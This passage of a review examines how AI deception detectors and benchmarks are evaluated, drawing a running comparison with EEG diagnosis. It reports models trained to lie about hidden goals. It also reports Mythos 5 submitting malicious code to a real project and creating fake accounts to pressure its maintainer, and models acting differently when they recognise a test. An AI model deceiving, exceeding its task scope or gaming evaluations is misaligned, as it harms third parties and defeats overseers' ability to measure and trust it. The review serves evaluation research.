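Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe three problems in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. First, deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, and the same may be true of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. Second, researchers often get models to lie by putting them in a story. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was guarding a secret facility and had to answer the President, it wrote a scene complete with gestures, and an author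 who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying. Third, an instruction can change what a model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept saying so when questioned, so its answer probably wasn't a lie.

Hopkins and colleagues had the same difficulty. When a second model checked their first set of labels using more complete information, about a quarter of the labels changed.

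In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to establish the models' beliefs first. They retrained two Qwen models to have hidden behaviours and deny them, which gave 13 test models. One set, for example, "knew" that the user was a woman but denied it when asked. The team kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They also checked that the belief affected other tasks. A model that "knew" the user was a woman should use the feminine verb form when translating "I went to the bakery" into French for her. On a set of such tasks, the models based on the newer Qwen version used the intended gender 78% of the time.

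The table compares median balanced accuracy and AUC for lies prompted by an instruction and lies trained into the models.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type | 0.85, AUC 0.91 | 0.52, AUC 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81, AUC 0.87 | 0.65, AUC 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85, AUC 0.93 | 0.50, AUC 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold, since an AUC of 0.75 is well above chance. The threshold also affected the results of the original study, in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and measured 73.2% after correcting it.

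Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the team had selected those lies because the reasoning revealed them. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular. Researchers can prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says only if they can already detect the lie, so the test excludes lies they cannot detect. A shorter account of the work, also titled *Did you lie?*, adds that asking the model does not solve the problem, since an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar faults on 17% to 27% of questions.

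### Probes that detected hidden goals

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest positive result. The team avoided most of the label problem in training by using statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, such as a tool's output. Anyone can check these labels without knowing what the model believes. The team collected 163,016 conversations in 28 families, balanced the labels, and controlled for length. They tested whether probes trained on these conversations could detect a different kind of falsehood, a model's denial of its own hidden goal.

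Seven of their eight test models came from Cooney and colleagues. Each model denied both the goal it had and goals it didn't have, so the wording of a denial did not reveal whether it was true. The team removed the written reasoning, asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. This is good evidence that a probe can carry over from simple contradictions to hidden goals, which the earlier probes did poorly.

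Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor had flagged in the written reasoning and honest denials that it had not flagged. The test therefore leaves out doubtful cases, as do EEG studies that compare clear-cut patients with healthy volunteers. The probes may also offer little advantage over asking the model whether it lied. The model's probability of admitting a lie gave a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

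The probe failed, with an AUC of 0.63, on a model trained to do badly at maths. The team argues that this model doesn't believe it has the hidden goal unless the conversation contains an example, and the AUC rose to 0.93 when one was included. They may be right, and they cite a separate method of reading activations in support. But if researchers can explain a probe's failures by deciding that the model wasn't lying, they need evidence about its beliefs that doesn't come from the probe, because otherwise no result could count against the probe.

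The number of conversations also overstates the variety of the training data, because only the 28 families are independent cases for a claim about new kinds of falsehood. Even so, 28 is more than most deception studies have used, and in a separate test on AI agents with hidden tasks, performance was still improving when the team reached the full dataset.

### Creating new cases and changing activations

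Probe researchers can change a single sentence in a prompt and run the model again, whereas psychiatrists can't give a patient the same past with one symptom removed. Smith and colleagues recommend this method for working out whether a behaviour is a reflex or a strategy. If a model misleads a user only when the user would otherwise object, the behaviour is less likely to be a simple reflex. The shared-instruction test by von Klinski and colleagues is another example of the method, and it required no new participants.

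Researchers can also intervene inside the model. To test whether a direction *w* affects behaviour, they replace the activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*w*,

where α sets the strength of the change, and let the model continue. This goes further than swapping the markers on chest X-rays, because it alters the system that the classifier is supposed to diagnose and not just the classifier's input. The EEG equivalent would be to change one brain rhythm and see whether the person's mood changed.

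Ying and colleagues tried this with their truth directions. Moving activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but moving them along the general direction, which predicted truth across all the kinds, made performance slightly worse. The general direction may therefore play no part in producing truthful answers, even though it was the best broad detector. A probe that uses it can still be useful, just as a blood test can detect a disease through a substance that doesn't cause it. But further training could change the model's honesty without changing the signal the probe measures, so developers would need to retest the probe after each round of training.

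## Behavioural tests of whole AI systems

Developers judge most AI systems by their behaviour, without reading their activations. They give a model a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks with an answer key, and publish the share it gets right. As with the EEG networks, a high score doesn't show how the model reached its answers.

### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include the benchmarks used to test them. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has memorised an answer can give it without being able to solve the problem, just as an EEG network can reproduce the label of a person whose recordings it was trained on.

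*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct test for contamination. The researchers gave four public models a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. It even reproduced a typing error. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced both the question and the reference answer in full. ERNIE did so for 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

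| Model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first to last, but it is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. For a fairer comparison, the published figures show that ERNIE solved about 86% of the GSM8K questions it did not leak (17.2% of the whole test, out of 19.9%) and 92% of those it did. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, the same calculation gives 97% and 99%. Contamination may have raised these two scores by only a few points. But ERNIE may also have trained on the questions it didn't write out, in which case its scores on the unleaked questions would be contaminated too.

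An EEG team can settle such a question by splitting the same recordings differently. Doing the same for a whole AI system would mean retraining it, so researchers usually look for test questions that were not in the training data. One way is to alter familiar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares results on 89 programming tasks with results on versions that have different requirements or starting code. The success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. The evidence for Kimi is more specific. In 9 of 63 tasks from another benchmark, an automatic judge found that Kimi stated rules which appear only in the hidden tests used for grading. Its predecessor did this in one task.

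*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, with 50 new research-level calculations in theoretical physics whose answers were not publicly available. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web access and 46 without it. Some experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so the team couldn't rule out leaks entirely, but contamination is an unlikely explanation for scores this high. The model attempted each problem once, and the 95% interval for 49 correct answers runs from about 90% to almost 100%. Contamination can therefore inflate a benchmark score even when the model is highly capable, much as segment-wise splits inflated the scores on the Malaysian recordings, where patients and controls did differ.

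### Related questions counted as independent

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so the answers are no more independent than EEG segments from one person. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed how to allow for this with a method from the social sciences:

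SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)].

SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* the number of questions, *s*ᵢ the score on question *i*, and *s̄* the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test, 1.88 times on MGSM, which has the same maths questions in many languages, and only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a factor of 3.05 means that about a ninth as many independent questions would have given the same precision as the DROP questions.

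The clustering is even stronger in *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 6,690 questions about maintaining equipment such as chillers and boilers. The team generated all the questions from 118 rules written by experts, and estimates that they provide as much information as about 130 independent questions. The best model scored 73.6%. The margin of error on that score would be roughly one percentage point with 6,690 independent questions, but it is nearly eight points with 130. The top three models scored within one point of each other, and the team's rule-level tests couldn't separate them.

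Some recent benchmarks account for clustering. *DataTrace* (2026) has 896 runs by AI agents in 13 environments, and calculates its error bars by resampling environments instead of individual runs. The results separate strong models from weak ones, but not models ranked close together.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that safety tests have the same problem when researchers generate the prompts from a few templates. It also discusses a test in which Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, answered four of 328 prompts with a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of harmful responses is a different quantity, because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. That share is the one that matters for users, but Anthropic did not report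 it.

### Errors in the answer key

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. They then consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, and these experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in all of these cases, so the original answer key would have understated the model's ability.

Checking an answer key only where a strong model disagrees with it can favour that model, because errors they share go unnoticed. The risk is small here because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so the model and the expert are unlikely to reach the same wrong number unless they relied on the same faulty source.

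Programming tests have had more serious errors. SWE-bench Verified gives models 500 faults to fix in real software and grades each fix with tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned.

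The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. A much higher score could mean that a model had learned the hidden requirements during training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on the software's later release notes. An EEG classifier that matched unreliable diagnoses too closely would raise the same suspicion.

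The tests also accept wrong solutions. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) used results from stricter tests of the same software fixes. For the median system, the stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the fixes that had passed. This rate differed between systems by about two points, while neighbours in the ranking were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

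Errors like these are easier to correct than errors in psychiatric diagnosis. An expert can redo a calculation or rerun a program, but no objective test can show which of two clinicians is right about a patient's depression.

### Tests that do not resemble use

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure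 its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full report on this investigation, describes an experiment on what the model would have done with better information. The team went back to the moment just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the summary Mythos 5 had of its earlier work. The evidence indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The team then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, and separately asked it about the situation.

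After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the team observed, even with all 16 additions. An extra section telling it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 would therefore have done well on a safety test made up of direct questions. Such a test measures what a model says about an attack, but poorly predicts what the model does during a long, difficult task. EEG studies that leave out people with uncertain diagnoses have the same weakness. Five of the six other models in the experiment also often attacked after answering that an attack would cause harm. The results depended on the wording of the question, however, and when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models, including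 Mythos 5.

Tests of ability can also differ from actual use. De Silva and colleagues inverted the conditions in some of their maintenance questions, which made the original answer wrong. The best model still chose the original answer 63% of the time, so it seems to have recognised the type of question without working through the conditions. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in physics research, after someone has chosen a question and made it precise. A score of 98% on such calculations doesn't show that a model can do those earlier steps.

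### When the model recognises the test

All the problems so far have a counterpart in EEG research. Language models add another, because the test is part of the model's input and signs that it is a test can change the model's behaviour, whereas a patient's brain does not adapt to the classifier.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target. They recorded how often models tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders, such as the maintainers of public software.

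| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also suspected much more often that the challenge was a test of whether they would respect limits. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, and identified the purpose 45% of the time when the team asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models attacked less because of better training or because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute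 disagree about the explanation.

A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it would be in use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it took them to be real. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task. The incident itself is another reason to take the attacks seriously, because Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated and still attacked that person. Some of its arguments were plainly invalid. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too.

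Anthropic also looks inside its models for signs that they recognise they are being tested. cheema (2026) discusses the company's figures for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of audit transcripts, internal evidence connected the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that these figures don't show how the awareness changed the behaviour, or by how much.

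One way to measure the effect is to give a model the same request with and without wording that presents it as an evaluation. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a pilot in which this wording affected a model's harmful responses differently before and after it was trained as an assistant (p = 0.025). The pilot had 1,680 trials but only 20 different requests, so the result is tentative.

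### Why a clean split does not solve this

A clean split between training and test data ensures that the test items are new to the model, but the model can still recognise a new scenario as a test from its style or from unrealistic details.

Suppose that a model recognises a share *q* of test runs, misbehaves at a rate *a* when it does, and at a rate *b* when it doesn't. The test then measures

observed rate = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

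In an invented example, one model recognises 95% of test runs as tests and never attacks in them, but attacks in 60% of the others. Its observed attack rate is 0.05 × 60% = 3%. A second model attacks in 3% of runs whether or not it recognises a test. Both have the same observed rate, but in real use the first would attack 20 times as often as the second if nothing looked like a test. Thousands more scenarios of the same kind would make the 3% estimate more precise but would not distinguish the two models.

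Cues that reveal a test to an AI model are a confound, like the hum in the hospital ward. The hum distorts only the classifier's output, but the cues can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. A second benchmark from another team is the closest equivalent to external validation in medicine, but it may not help because the model can recognise that as a test too.

Making tests more realistic is a better remedy than counting only the runs in which the model doesn't mention being tested. Those runs may differ from the rest in other ways, and a model may recognise a test without writing it down. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated runs that the models they tested could not reliably distinguish from real use. Later models may be better at telling them apart, so evaluators have to check this again for each one. Removing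 every cue is also difficult. In another experiment, AISI placed an AI agent in an isolated environment and took steps to conceal where it was running, but the agent still identified the institute by name.

### Replaced models, shared errors and repeated runs

Researchers took more than 30 years to find out that frontal alpha asymmetry is of little use for diagnosing depression, and they could do so because the human brain did not change between studies. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a result for one model may not hold for the next, as the figures for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 illustrate. The tests change too. Dong and colleagues examined 57 documents that seven developers published with their leading models between 2024 and 2026. Only about a third of the results on agent tasks were comparable with those for the same developer's previous leading model. These changes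 make validation harder because evidence goes out of date before others can replicate it.

A test of one copy of a model applies to all identical copies used in the same way, whereas a health service can't judge one clinician's accuracy from another's. But a model is also likely to repeat the same mistake for everyone who brings it the same kind of case, as a widely used EEG classifier would, while clinicians make partly different mistakes. Rare failures therefore matter more when one model serves millions of people. If people sent Claude 2 a million different prompts like the 328 in its safety test, the interval of 0.33% to 3.09% would mean harmful responses to between 3,300 and 30,900 of them.

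Asking the same model to repeat a judgement adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined models that judged ten times whether each answer was correct. On one benchmark, the ten judgements gave only as much information as one to two independent ones. Across all the settings in the study, treating repeated judgements as independent typically made the standard error 2.7 times too small.

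Being able to rerun a model is a clear advantage over studying patients. Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, could replay the same attack with different evidence. Repeated runs also reduce random variation in a score. If a model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, Miller gives the variance of its average score as

[Var(*x*) + E(σ²)/*K*]/*n*,

where Var(*x*) measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and E(σ²) measures how much its answers to the same question vary. In Miller's example, with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1, these are 1/12 and 1/6. A second run then cuts the variance by a third, but even unlimited runs can cut it by only two thirds. The rest depends on which questions are in the test, so reruns can't replace new questions.

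*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, reports two kinds of error bar. One shows how much a score would change with different tasks, and the other shows how much it would change if the model repeated the same tasks. Claims about how a model will perform on new tasks should use the first.

Replays of an agent's behaviour are also informative only if the model acts as it would outside the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.
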